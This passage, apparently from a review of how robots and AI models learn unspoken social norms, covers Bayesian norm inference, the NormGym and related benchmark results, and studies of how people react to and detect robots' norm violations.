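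The robot can already use these probabilities to choose a route. In the earlier delivery example, it should go round whenever it estimates more than a 40% chance that crossing is forbidden. With the television on, that chance is 0.79 + 0.14 = 0.93, so it goes behind the chairs. With the television off, the chance is only 0.14, so it takes the short way. If the robot instead obeyed a rule only when that rule's own probability had reached 95%, it would drive in front of the television when it was on, despite estimating a 93% chance that some rule forbids it.

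Updating each rule separately can lead the robot to obey a rule it doesn't need. Suppose it compares each rule only with "no norm", starting from even odds. After the same three crossings, it gives "do not cross while the set is on" a probability of 0.92 and "never enter the front half" a probability of 0.68. It would probably obey both and make needless detours whenever the set was off. When it compares all three possibilities together, the better rule explains the complaint, and the probability of the other falls to 0.14.

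Now a care assistant crosses with the set on and nobody says anything. The probabilities become 0.14 for no norm, 0.73 for the rule about the set being on and 0.13 for the front half. A single tolerated violation weakens the robot's belief in the norm only slightly, because the robot expects residents to let 40% of violations pass. But if residents always forgive the staff, the robot will gradually conclude that anyone may cross. To avoid this, it needs to consider a fourth possibility, that staff may cross and others may not.

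The calculation can only compare the listed rules, so if the resident was complaining about muddy shoes, the robot would still count the complaint as evidence of a rule about crossing. It also treats complaints as independent, even if they all come from the same resident.

### NormGym: fifty arbitrary norms

The robot in this example has a short list of rules, and somebody has chosen its likelihoods. A language model can generate its own hypotheses, so it could in principle learn a norm that no engineer anticipated. Li and colleagues tested this in NormGym, published in November 2026.

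NormGym is a grid world in which agents move one square at a time or wait. Between six and ten agents share a room, such as a café or a library, and each wears a shirt in one of three colours, which marks its social group. An AI model controls the newcomer, whose task might be to order at the counter and then leave. Simple planning programs control the others. One of these agents ignores the norm, so that the newcomer has violations to learn from. When any agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step.

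The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't recall them from its training, as it could with the familiar norms in NormAct. They fall into four families:

- access (12 norms), such as leaving only by the left door
- procedure (11), such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- coordination (16), such as queuing in a zigzag
- allocation (11), such as seating each shirt colour in a different part of the room.

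The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step the model receives an image and a written description, chooses a move, and records its current guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. Its final guess is then fixed, and the model uses it in three tests in the café and three in an unfamiliar room. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

| Joint success (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new room |
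|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best person on each of 25 norms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3% in the café. The large models could mostly do the tasks. On task success, which ignores violations, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm helped most with queues, where its score rose from 20.8% to 91.7%.

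The models' scores in the new room suggest that they had learned something more general than a route through the café. But small differences between the models' scores are less reliable than they appear, because each model learned each norm only once and used that one description in all the tests.

Li and colleagues had fifty people try two norms each, or about four people per norm, and reported only the best performance on each norm. The resulting human score of 88% shows that people can learn these norms in the time available. The average person may have done much worse, so the comparison doesn't show how far Claude Opus 5 is from typical human performance.

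Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a million steps for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of network achieved 100% task success in the café but only 6.7% joint success. With the penalties, its joint success rose to 8.0% and its task success fell to 10.7%, because it spent over half its steps waiting. A care robot that never left its charging dock would also avoid sanctions without learning the norm.

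### Learning from other people's mistakes

The stronger models improved their descriptions of the norm quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although they kept breaking the norm and getting penalties. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. The human participants more often said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own mistakes.

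In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that it must stay more than six squares away from agents of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but the model kept the rule until it received a penalty itself. With the likelihoods from the television example, four such violations would have cut the odds that the rule existed by a factor of about 32. The model's memory held only the last ten steps, but these would have included about 30 violations on average.

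The newcomer may have learned more from its own violations than from those it observed partly because of the test's design. The prompt included text reporting the newcomer's own sanctions, whereas sanctions against others appeared only as red marks in the image. A model that reads text more reliably than images would learn more from its own penalties. But this wouldn't explain why the newcomer ignored compliant moves, because the prompt also listed the other agents' positions.

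Training a model on the task helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful of their four methods trained the model to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, but its joint success in the full test rose only from 0 to 13.7% (7 of 51 trials). It still hardly updated its beliefs after observing other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

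NormGym also leaves out much of what makes real reactions hard to read. Its norms never change, its sanctions are immediate and visible to everyone, and its other agents follow a script. In a care home, a resident may say nothing to the care assistant and complain to the manager the next day. Models that struggle with a red X would probably do worse with a delayed, private complaint, though newer models may do better.

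Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models to supply the starting probabilities for a Bayesian learner. NormGym's results make this look promising, because the models often proposed reasonable rules but weighed the evidence badly. An explicit Bayesian calculation would have discarded the six-square rule within a few steps.

### Copying habits along with norms

A newcomer that watches others has to decide which parts of their behaviour matter. Suppose one care assistant always straightens the curtain on her way behind the chairs. The residents don't care about the curtain, so a robot that also straightens it is over-imitating.

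Wynn and colleagues studied this problem in a text-only experiment in October 2026. Two agents running GPT-5-nano discussed hard multiple-choice questions and followed a hidden norm in every message. There were 48 possible norms, such as including a smiley, starting with the invented word "gramblix", or replacing "and" with "drendal". A newcomer running Gemma-3 4B could join the discussion, but if its message broke the norm, the others answered only "No response." Reading the others' reasoning improved the newcomer's own answers, so it had a reason to learn the norm.

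A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, a separate model that analyzes the transcripts and edits the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They built four versions of the module and ran them on three models. Modules running on Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average across norms, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

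Success depended heavily on the wording of the norm. One version running on Qwen3 8B followed the rule about starting with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time but an otherwise identical rule about "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. A system that had really learned to infer what a community enforces shouldn't depend so much on which nonsense word the rule uses.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these too. In general, the better a module followed the norm, the more habits it copied. In one case, the real norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but the module described a rule that required the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and it made up a purpose for each.

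Two of the four modules received only messages that complied with the norm, so they had no sanctions to learn from. At best, they could have detected that both agents followed the norm while only one agent had each habit. The other two modules also used the newcomer's failed messages or the others' reactions. These modules copied somewhat less but still copied a lot, which is stronger evidence that the models had trouble using sanctions.

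### When copying has a cost

Wynn and colleagues tested whether newcomers would become more selective by limiting them to 200 words per message and giving the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied this habit would have little room left for its answer. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the norm both fell by more than half, even though the modules had information about the limit.

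The researchers conclude that the models kept copying despite the disadvantage. Their main evidence is that performance fell most for the modules that had previously copied the most. This is plausible, but long habits also clutter the transcripts, which may have made the norm harder to find.

Young children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them to be norms. Wynn and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research in which preschoolers copied such actions less when they had to give something up to do so. Wynn and colleagues did not test children, and a child copying an adult's movements faces a very different task from a language model editing a message. Still, the comparison suggests that a robot may reasonably copy an action whose purpose it doesn't know if the action takes little effort, such as straightening the curtain, but should have better evidence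 before copying one that delays every delivery.

NormGym reports better results for a stronger model. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had previously followed perfectly, but gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, and in one it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way. Over-imitation may therefore be partly a weakness of smaller models, although this test covered only norms that the model had already mastered.

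Even the best model in NormGym, Claude Opus 5, included many rules that didn't exist in its final descriptions. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the rules each model described. It classed 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules as spurious and another 29% as restatements of the task instructions. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a compulsory exit route and no-go areas. Joint success doesn't penalise such additions unless they stop the newcomer from finishing its task. A care robot with the same tendency might never annoy the residents but take twice as long as necessary to bring their parcels.

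Wynn and colleagues suggest that a learner should work out whether the community would still have objected if one behaviour had been different. The care robot could test this by leaving the curtain alone and seeing whether anyone minds. Testing the television norm this way would mean blocking the screen, so the robot should preferably wait until someone else walks past the screen and watch how the residents react.

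## How people react when a robot breaks a norm

If the robot drives between the six residents and their television without waiting for someone else to walk past the screen, they will probably be annoyed. What they conclude about the robot depends on why they think it did this. One resident may assume it didn't notice the television, while another may think it noticed but drove through anyway because the route was shorter.

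### Lack of ability or lack of integrity

Researchers who study trust would say that the resident who thinks the robot missed the television judges that it lacks *ability*, meaning it can't do what people expect, while the one who thinks it drove through regardless judges that it lacks *integrity*, meaning it doesn't keep to principles that others accept. Some researchers add a lack of *benevolence*, which means not caring about other people's interests.

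*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* compares people's feelings after a human or a robot partner let them down in each of these ways. When the partner failed because it lacked ability, participants' good mood fell more if the partner was a robot, perhaps because they expected more competence from a machine.

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that people project expectations of proper conduct onto robots and can react to a breach much as they would to a person's. They do so even though a robot presumably has no principles to betray. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, found that people explained a speaker's behaviour by its dispositions whether the speaker was a human or a robot, even though other people determine everything a robot says.

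People can see the same offence as a malfunction or as deliberate, depending on how the robot commits it. Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017), in *To err is robot*, describe an experiment by Short and colleagues in which a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. Players thought the robot was malfunctioning when it announced a different hand gesture from the one it had made, but thought it was cheating deliberately when it changed its gesture.

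A breach of etiquette is probably just as ambiguous. A robot that stops in front of the television and turns from side to side looks confused, while one that says "I'll just squeeze past" seems to know it is in the way. Residents may forgive the robot as ignorant the first time it crosses in front of the television, but become less generous after they have corrected it three times.

The actual cause of the violation may not match any of these impressions. In the earlier delivery example, a robot with no penalty for blocking the screen lacks ability, because it has never learned the norm. If its designer set the penalty at 5 points, the robot would take the norm into account but still choose the short route, because going round loses 8 points. That is about as close as this robot comes to lacking integrity, but the residents would see the same movement in both cases.

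### A robot that steals a cup

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023), a University of Waterloo thesis, reports an experiment in which a robot misbehaved by design. Sixty people, averaging about 24 years old, each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The players took turns finding household objects in a laboratory, and each person believed every object they found was worth two dollars.

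For half the participants, Fetch followed the rules. For the other half, it behaved well on its first turn and then broke one norm on each of the next four:

- it rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" that carried a note asking people not to move them
- it ran over its time and used up half of the participant's next turn
- it made a loud noise when it found an object, although the participant had heard that researchers nearby needed quiet
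- it took a cup from the participant's tray, which cost the participant two dollars.

Afterwards, both groups filled in questionnaires. The last column of this table shows a standard measure of effect size, the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread within them.

| Measure and range | Robot followed norms | Robot broke norms | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.52 |
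| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.81 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.53 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.35 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.02 |

The effect of 0.52 on trust is moderate. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one whose robot had misbehaved would report less trust about 64% of the time and more discomfort about 72% of the time. Enjoyment was lower when the robot misbehaved but high in both groups.

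The difference in competence could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment but concludes that the robot's perceived competence suffered, which the figures in the thesis support only weakly.

A small loss of perceived competence makes sense, because Lawrence wanted the violations to look deliberate. Fetch announced "Don't mind if I do, haha" as it took the cup. It also got the objects it was after, so participants had little reason to think it incapable. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to apparent lapses of integrity than of how they react to clumsiness.

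Participants also rated each violation separately. Only the lost time and the stolen cup, where they directly lost something, scored above the midpoint of the scale for how much they bothered participants. But the stolen cup and the rammed boxes changed participants' opinion of the robot most. Likewise, a care assistant in the common room who isn't watching the programme might not be annoyed when the robot blocks the view, but might still think less of the robot.

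In video recordings, people talked more and showed more anger, surprise and amusement when the robot broke norms. Lawrence also measured tiny changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, which become more frequent when a person is aroused. Faulty sensors and other technical problems left usable data for only 25 people. Those whose robot misbehaved had more of these changes during all four violations than while quietly reading a story. The other group showed no such difference during the same turns. Heart-rate differences from reading were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

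Lawrence interprets the arousal as possible stress or agitation, but it could also reflect amusement, which was more common in the same group. A loud noise can also make anyone sweat, whether or not it breaks a norm.

A larger problem with the comparison is that Fetch's misbehavior also affected who won. When Fetch followed the rules, it could find at most three of its five objects, so the participant typically won. When it misbehaved, it often won by one object, and the stolen cup decided the game. Some of the lost enjoyment, and perhaps some of the lost trust, may therefore come from losing to the robot. A fairer test would include a group that lost to a robot that followed the rules.

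### When a more expressive robot makes mistakes

People might forgive a robot more readily if it seemed friendly. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk face to face with Pepper, a humanoid robot, to test the effect of its expressiveness. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". For the rest, it stayed motionless and gave none of these signals.

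In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three sessions with the robot Pepper. Each session began with four minutes of small talk on topics such as travel or music. He then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise his ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

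Trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply, as did Pepper's influence on the men's decisions, which dropped from 0.25 to 0.10 according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Measuring behaviour is valuable because people's ratings and actions don't always agree. Mirnig and colleagues cite work by Robinette and colleagues in which people thought less of an emergency guide robot after its first error but were just as willing to follow it the next time.

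The main difference between the two versions of Pepper was in participants' biological responses. When the expressive robot made mistakes, activity rose in two areas at the front of the brain. One monitors uncertainty and broken expectations, and the other helps people work out what somebody intends. Men whose two areas worked together more closely had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. Higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust in the robot, and lower trust with less influence by the robot. This chain of associations did not appear with the motionless robot.

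In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) interpret this to mean that people treat an expressive robot's error as a social violation and a motionless robot's error as a technical fault. That would fit the distinction between integrity and ability, since people look for intentions only in things they expect to have them.

The claim that expressiveness makes a robot's errors more damaging is stronger than the evidence for it. Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged both trust and the robot's influence, whether or not the robot was expressive. The claim rests largely on correlations from exploratory analyses, which can't show that oxytocin lowered anyone's trust. Brain activity in these areas is also only indirect evidence that someone is thinking about a robot's intentions.

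The robot's errors included rude behavior, such as interrupting someone, and illogical arguments for taking one survival item over another. People have good reason to ignore poor advice, so breaches of etiquette alone can't explain the drop in influence.

In the main experiment, the errors always came in the third session, when the men had spent a long time with the robot, so some of the decline could reflect boredom. Topoglu and colleagues ran validation analyses with the order varied, which gave small effects in the same direction. All the participants were young men from a Western population, they met only one kind of robot, and a hidden operator controlled it. The results may not carry over to elderly women in a care home or to a delivery robot without a face.

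### Bad manners and broken machinery

According to the 2018 review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, almost all the robot errors that researchers had studied were technical failures, and only a few studies had looked at violations of social norms.

In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) searched 201 videos from five earlier experiments for moments when something went wrong. The robots tended a bar, assembled wooden toys, asked pedestrians for directions or learned a task from a person who moved the robots' arms. The researchers found 578 such moments and classed 427 as violations of social norms and 151 as technical failures.

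People reacted differently to technical failures and norm violations. They laughed about three times as often during technical failures (0.33 times per failure, compared with 0.10 per norm violation) and looked at the experimenter twice as often. During norm violations, they spoke to the robot more, mainly to continue the task. Giuliani and colleagues suggest that people can recognise a purely technical fault and see no point in talking to the robot about it.

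In one video, a robot bartender kept asking a customer for his order while another customer watched, smiling and laughing. When the experimenter announced that the system had an error, the second customer stopped smiling and looked at the experimenter, even though the robot went on asking. The announcement had changed his explanation for the robot's behaviour. He had smiled at what looked like a norm violation, but on average people smiled more at technical failures, so a smile alone is weak evidence of what someone thinks has gone wrong.

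The 578 moments in these comparisons came from only 137 people, but the statistical tests treated each moment as independent. The robots and tasks also differed, so part of the contrast may come from which robot failed in which way.

The researchers' definition of a norm violation is also much broader than the one used for the television norm. It covers any departure from the expected steps of an interaction, such as a bartender asking for an order twice, which most customers would probably attribute to poor hearing rather than rudeness. *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction*, a study of children teaching a robot in a primary school, goes further and treats all the trouble it found as norm violations, even though the causes were technical. Of the violations in which the robot actively did something wrong, 44% were irrelevant comments and 33% were interruptions.

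Researchers usually decide for themselves what counts as an error, as *Should robots display what they hear?* points out, and participants may disagree. Lawrence avoided part of this problem by asking people whether they had noticed each violation and how serious it was.

### Why people sometimes like a flawed robot

Mirnig and colleagues staged similar errors in an experiment. Forty-five people, mostly students, answered questions from NAO, a small humanoid robot, and then built things from Lego at its request. With 21 of them, the robot made eight errors. Four were social errors. The robot twice fell silent for 15 seconds, once cut the person off, and once told them to throw three blocks on the floor. The other four were technical, such as getting stuck on a word or failing to grasp an object.

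People liked the faulty robot more than the flawless one, rating it 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.93. They rated the two about equally intelligent. Mirnig and colleagues had predicted this preference from the *pratfall effect*, the finding that a small blunder can make an impressive person more attractive by making them seem more human.

The results only partly fit that explanation. Participants rated the faulty robot as less humanlike on average (1.97 against 2.33), though that difference could be due to chance. The difference in liking only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and liking was one of three ratings the researchers compared. Because every participant in the error group saw both social and technical errors, nobody can tell which kind made the robot more likeable, or whether either would have done so alone.

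The result may still be real, because these errors did people almost no harm. A robot that says "yellow, yellow, yellow" during a Lego game is funny. But when the robot in Lawrence's experiment took what people thought was their money, they trusted it less and felt more uncomfortable. People's reactions also depend on which norm the robot breaks. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) cites a study of a robot that insulted people, cheated or swore during a game. The insults and cheating left people with lasting bad feelings, while the swearing amused them.

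In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) had 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds work with a mobile robot or a robot arm. The robot was either polite, greeting people and offering them choices, or strict, doing neither. It either did the task correctly or made mistakes. Participants preferred a strict robot that got the task right to a polite one that got it wrong.

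On the other hand, *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) concludes that people will trust a robot that pays attention to them even if it is wrong. In that experiment, the attentive robot followed the participant around while the other robot waited in place. Following someone shows interest in what they are doing, which a greeting may not.

These results suggest that residents might find it endearing if the care robot bumped gently into a chair and said "oops". They would be less likely to be charmed if the robot blocked the screen and made them miss the answer to a quiz question, and a polite greeting as it did so probably wouldn't help much.

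### Whether people hold robots to human norms

A resident might think it equally wrong for a robot and a care assistant to block the television, yet blame the robot less. Research on this topic mostly measures how people react to violations, which is only indirect evidence about whether they apply the same norm to robots and humans.

Results conflict on whether people react more strongly when a robot or a human breaks a norm. Lawrence's review describes a study by Joosse and colleagues in which a person or a robot came too close to someone. People did more to compensate, in both friendly and unfriendly ways, when the intruder was human. In a study by Haring and colleagues, people reacted more strongly to a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors than to a human who did, and they rated the robot as less warm and less competent.

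People may have reacted more strongly to the cheating robot because they didn't think a robot could cheat. A badly adjusted machine might stand too close by accident, but changing its gesture after seeing the opponent's looks deliberate. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* offers some support for this. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a robot that cheated, swore, insulted them or merely stretched its hand. All three violations provoked strong emotions, but only cheating made people talk to the robot more.

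Korman and colleagues got a different result with videos of milder offences, in which a robot jumped a queue, dropped litter or behaved badly in a lift. According to Lawrence, viewers tended to dismiss these acts as unintentional or implausible, and attributed fewer mental states to the robot than to a human who did the same. Frazier and colleagues, who also used videos, found that people saw a robot that followed norms as more intentional and more trustworthy than one that broke them.

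Videos let researchers show everyone the same act and easily compare reactions to a human and a robot. But the act doesn't affect the viewer. Someone who watches a robot push in front of a stranger in a queue can calmly consider whether it meant to, while the person who now has to wait longer may not bother. Studies of live encounters are therefore better evidence of how annoyed people get, and videos may be adequate for learning which acts they consider wrong.

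None of these studies tested norms that apply only to robots. For example, residents might let a care assistant cross in front of the screen but expect a robot to go round. To find such differences, researchers would have to ask people what humans and robots are each allowed to do, as well as how bad an act is when each of them does it.

### Whether a robot can weaken people's own norms

A robot that breaks a norm might also change what people consider acceptable. If it crosses in front of the television every day and nothing happens, visitors may start to do the same.

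Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, argue that a robot could weaken people's moral norms just by asking a question. Many robots that understand speech ask for clarification as soon as a request is ambiguous, before their software checks whether the act is permissible. If such a robot is told to punch Sean and knows of more than one Sean, it might ask which one. The question implies that the robot is willing to punch one of them, even if it would refuse once it had the answer.

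To test this, Jackson and Williams showed videos to people recruited online. Everyone first watched a short conversation establishing that the computers in a laboratory were important. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock one over, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. In the next video, a man asked the robot either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over. The robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right, and the viewers answered the same two questions again.

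Jackson and Williams report that the robot's clarification question about knocking over a computer made viewers think the robot was more willing to do it and weakened their own view that doing it would be wrong. They asked viewers about both before and after the second video and included a harmless request for comparison, which rules out that clarification questions in general have this effect.

But the two videos differ in the man's request as well as the robot's reply. A viewer who hears a man in the laboratory ask a robot to knock over a computer may conclude that the computer is broken or that the man has permission to destroy it, without caring any less about property. Another video, in which the man makes the same request and the robot refuses, would help separate his influence from the robot's.

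The experiment also measured viewers' opinions about what a robot is permitted to do, immediately after they watched a ten-second video. It did not test whether viewers became more willing to damage anything themselves, or whether the change lasted. Jackson and Williams limit their claim to how people apply the norm in that context.

*If you Cheat, I Cheat* (Ayub, Hu and colleagues, 2021) measured behaviour instead, and found that college students who had been exposed to cheating on a task with a robot were more likely to cheat on it themselves. The researchers attribute this to the influence of classmates, so the result shows that norms can weaken around a robot, but not that the robot was the cause.

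In the common room, visitors would probably be guided more by how the residents react to the robot than by the robot itself. If the residents grumble each time it crosses, anyone watching learns that the norm still holds. Silence would be a worse sign for the norm, especially if the residents stay quiet only because they see no point in scolding a machine.

### What happens on the pavement

Participants in laboratory studies have volunteered to meet a robot, and many of them like technology. They also know that somebody is watching. In the videos that Giuliani and colleagues studied, people laughed an average of 0.22 times per error when they could see the experimenter and 0.01 times when they couldn't. Much of their apparent reaction to the robot may therefore be directed at the other people in the room.

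Studying robots on public streets avoids some of these problems, but research on norm violations has rarely done so. Only 27 of the 201 videos showed a robot on the street, where it asked for directions, and the experimenters were visible in most of those 27.

Far more people now encounter delivery robots than any experiment could recruit. Pedestrians complain about robots that block their way, and some people kick them or tip them over. These incidents are good evidence that robots break norms outside the laboratory and that strangers don't always tolerate it. They also show that the same violation can be more serious for some people than for others. A robot that stops at a dropped kerb is a nuisance to someone who can step round it, but it may leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

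Incident reports are much weaker evidence about causes. A man who kicks a robot may be angry that it got in his way, or he may resent the company that owns it, fear for his job or want to make his friends laugh. A report that records only the kick fits all of these explanations. People may also damage robots that are behaving well.

Reports also do not show how common these reactions are. A dramatic video can spread widely, while thousands of people who stepped aside in mild irritation leave no record. Complaints may rise because robots are behaving worse, because there are more of them, or because the operator has made complaining easier. Even a rate of complaints per trip would combine trips on busy and quiet streets.

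An operator could learn more by having its robots wait for pedestrians to pass on randomly chosen days, then comparing complaints and damage per thousand trips between those days and the others. If both were lower on the days the robots waited, that would be good evidence that the robots' behavior toward pedestrians had been part of the cause. This comparison would still miss people who are annoyed but say nothing, so researchers would also need to interview some passers-by.

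## Detecting a violation and revising what was learned

To learn from a resident's frown, the delivery robot has to detect it, determine whether the robot's action caused it, work out which feature of the action was wrong, and change its rules or reward weights. If it makes a mistake at any of these steps, the robot can learn a false norm. Researchers have put most of their effort into the first step, detecting the reaction.

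### Noticing a reaction

ERR@HRI is a series of competitions in which teams try to detect a robot's errors from people's behaviour. The first, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024), used recordings of a robot coaching people on their well-being. The second, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), used nearly 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant.

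Software extracted 581 features from these recordings, describing facial movements, head position, tone of voice and the words spoken. Head position roughly indicates where someone is looking, and the record of who is speaking shows pauses. A classifier then labeled overlapping three-second stretches as containing an error or not.

Cao and colleagues distinguished errors in which the robot departs from its design, for example by interrupting, from those in which the user breaks in to correct the robot, even if it is working as designed. Breaches of etiquette often resemble the second kind, since a robot that drives in front of the television may be doing what its designer intended.

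The organisers' detector caught 39.5% of the departures from design, with 163 false alarms, and 29.0% of the errors that users tried to correct, with 97 false alarms. Going by the published scores, only about 34 of the 197 alarms for departures from design were correct, and about 9 of the 106 for errors that users tried to correct. The test used 20 of the 101 sessions, or about three hours if they were of average length, so false alarms for departures from design came almost once a minute. Two teams beat this detector on each task.

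The same detector was 97% accurate on the errors that users tried to correct. But only about 3% of the stretches contained such an error, so a detector that never flagged an error would have scored about the same.

Detectors also need to be quick. Teams could use stretches of up to 12 seconds to detect departures from design. In the earlier delivery example, the robot crossed in front of the television in 10 seconds, so it could be out of the way before a detector using the full 12 seconds had finished analyzing the residents' faces. The robot would then have to work out which of its recent movements they had reacted to.

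*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) gave teams webcam recordings of faces. In one task, the recordings were of 45 people watching 46 videos, 40 of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The organisers' detector had to detect from a viewer's face whether the video contained a failure. Its macro-F1 was 0.502, barely better than chance, because it labelled almost everything a failure.

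Another task would be more useful for keeping a robot from annoying people. Twenty-nine people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome, and the detector had to identify whether each viewer expected things to go badly. If this worked well, the care robot could stop at the edge of the gap when a resident expected a bad outcome. The detector scored an AUC of 0.564, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Three teams beat the organisers' detectors on at least one task, but the paper doesn't give their scores.

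These competitions tested detectors on people who were not in the training data, which is harder because people show their reactions differently. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded facial reactions with a camera worn around the neck and pointed at the chin. Their detector outperformed standard video-based methods and generalised especially well to new data from people in its training set. A care robot sees the same residents every day, so it could probably benefit from learning how each of them reacts. However, few residents would want to wear the camera.

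### When people notice but don't show it

Even a better detector can't recognize a mistake from people's reactions if they don't visibly react. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had 40 people each hold six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face. The robot followed a script in which it sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant comment. After each exchange, people pressed a button to report whether the robot had made a mistake. They reported mistakes in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges.

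Janssens and colleagues built several detectors from users' facial expressions, but none beat guessing, and the best had an AUC of 0.48. The same approach reached an AUC of 0.78 on short online clips of people who looked obviously confused, so it could recognise a clear expression.

The researchers then showed 20 of the exchanges, without sound, to 17 other people. These raters were right 56% of the time and agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Fourteen of the 20 exchanges contained no reported mistake, so someone who always answered "no mistake" would have scored 70%. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it, and suggest designing robots that ask for feedback when they need it.

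The button may have made people less expressive by giving them another way to report mistakes. The mistakes also had no consequences for them, and the raters might have done better with sound. But norm violations may be hard to detect even with good data. Janssens and colleagues describe a system by Trung and colleagues that detected a robot's technical failures from head and shoulder movements, with an AUC of up to 0.66. The system worked less well when the robot broke a social norm or met unfamiliar people.

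People reacted more openly to a robot in a university corridor. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm there for about three weeks and recorded 39 orders involving 49 people. They had the arm sometimes leave out the cup or the capsule. People consistently responded with words, laughter and movements, perhaps because a missing cup is more obvious than a clumsy remark about a recipe and matters more to someone who wants coffee.

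But people also reacted to other people, phones and their surroundings. They laughed at 35% of the robot's errors, and at other moments in 33% of the orders. Laughter was probably still more frequent around errors, since an order took over five minutes on average, but one laugh is weak evidence that the robot has done something wrong. Groups produced more useful signals than individuals, but also more irrelevant ones. This would be a problem in the common room, where the six residents form a group and the television constantly gives them something else to react to.

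### Whether language models can judge an interaction

A vision-language model could use the whole conversation instead of only a face. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language and vision-language models on videos of people talking with Jibo, a tabletop robot. Three trained students had marked where Jibo behaved well or made a social error, such as interrupting or missing someone's emotion. For each error, they also recorded a reason and what Jibo should have done instead.

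The benchmark has eight tasks, and people beat the best model on seven of them. These four are closest to what the care robot needs:

| Question about a segment | Best model's accuracy (%) | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a social error? | 55 | 77 |
| Is this an error, good behaviour or neither? | 32 | 57 |
| Why was this an error? (five options) | 55 | 63 |
| What should the robot have done? (five options) | 48 | 54 |

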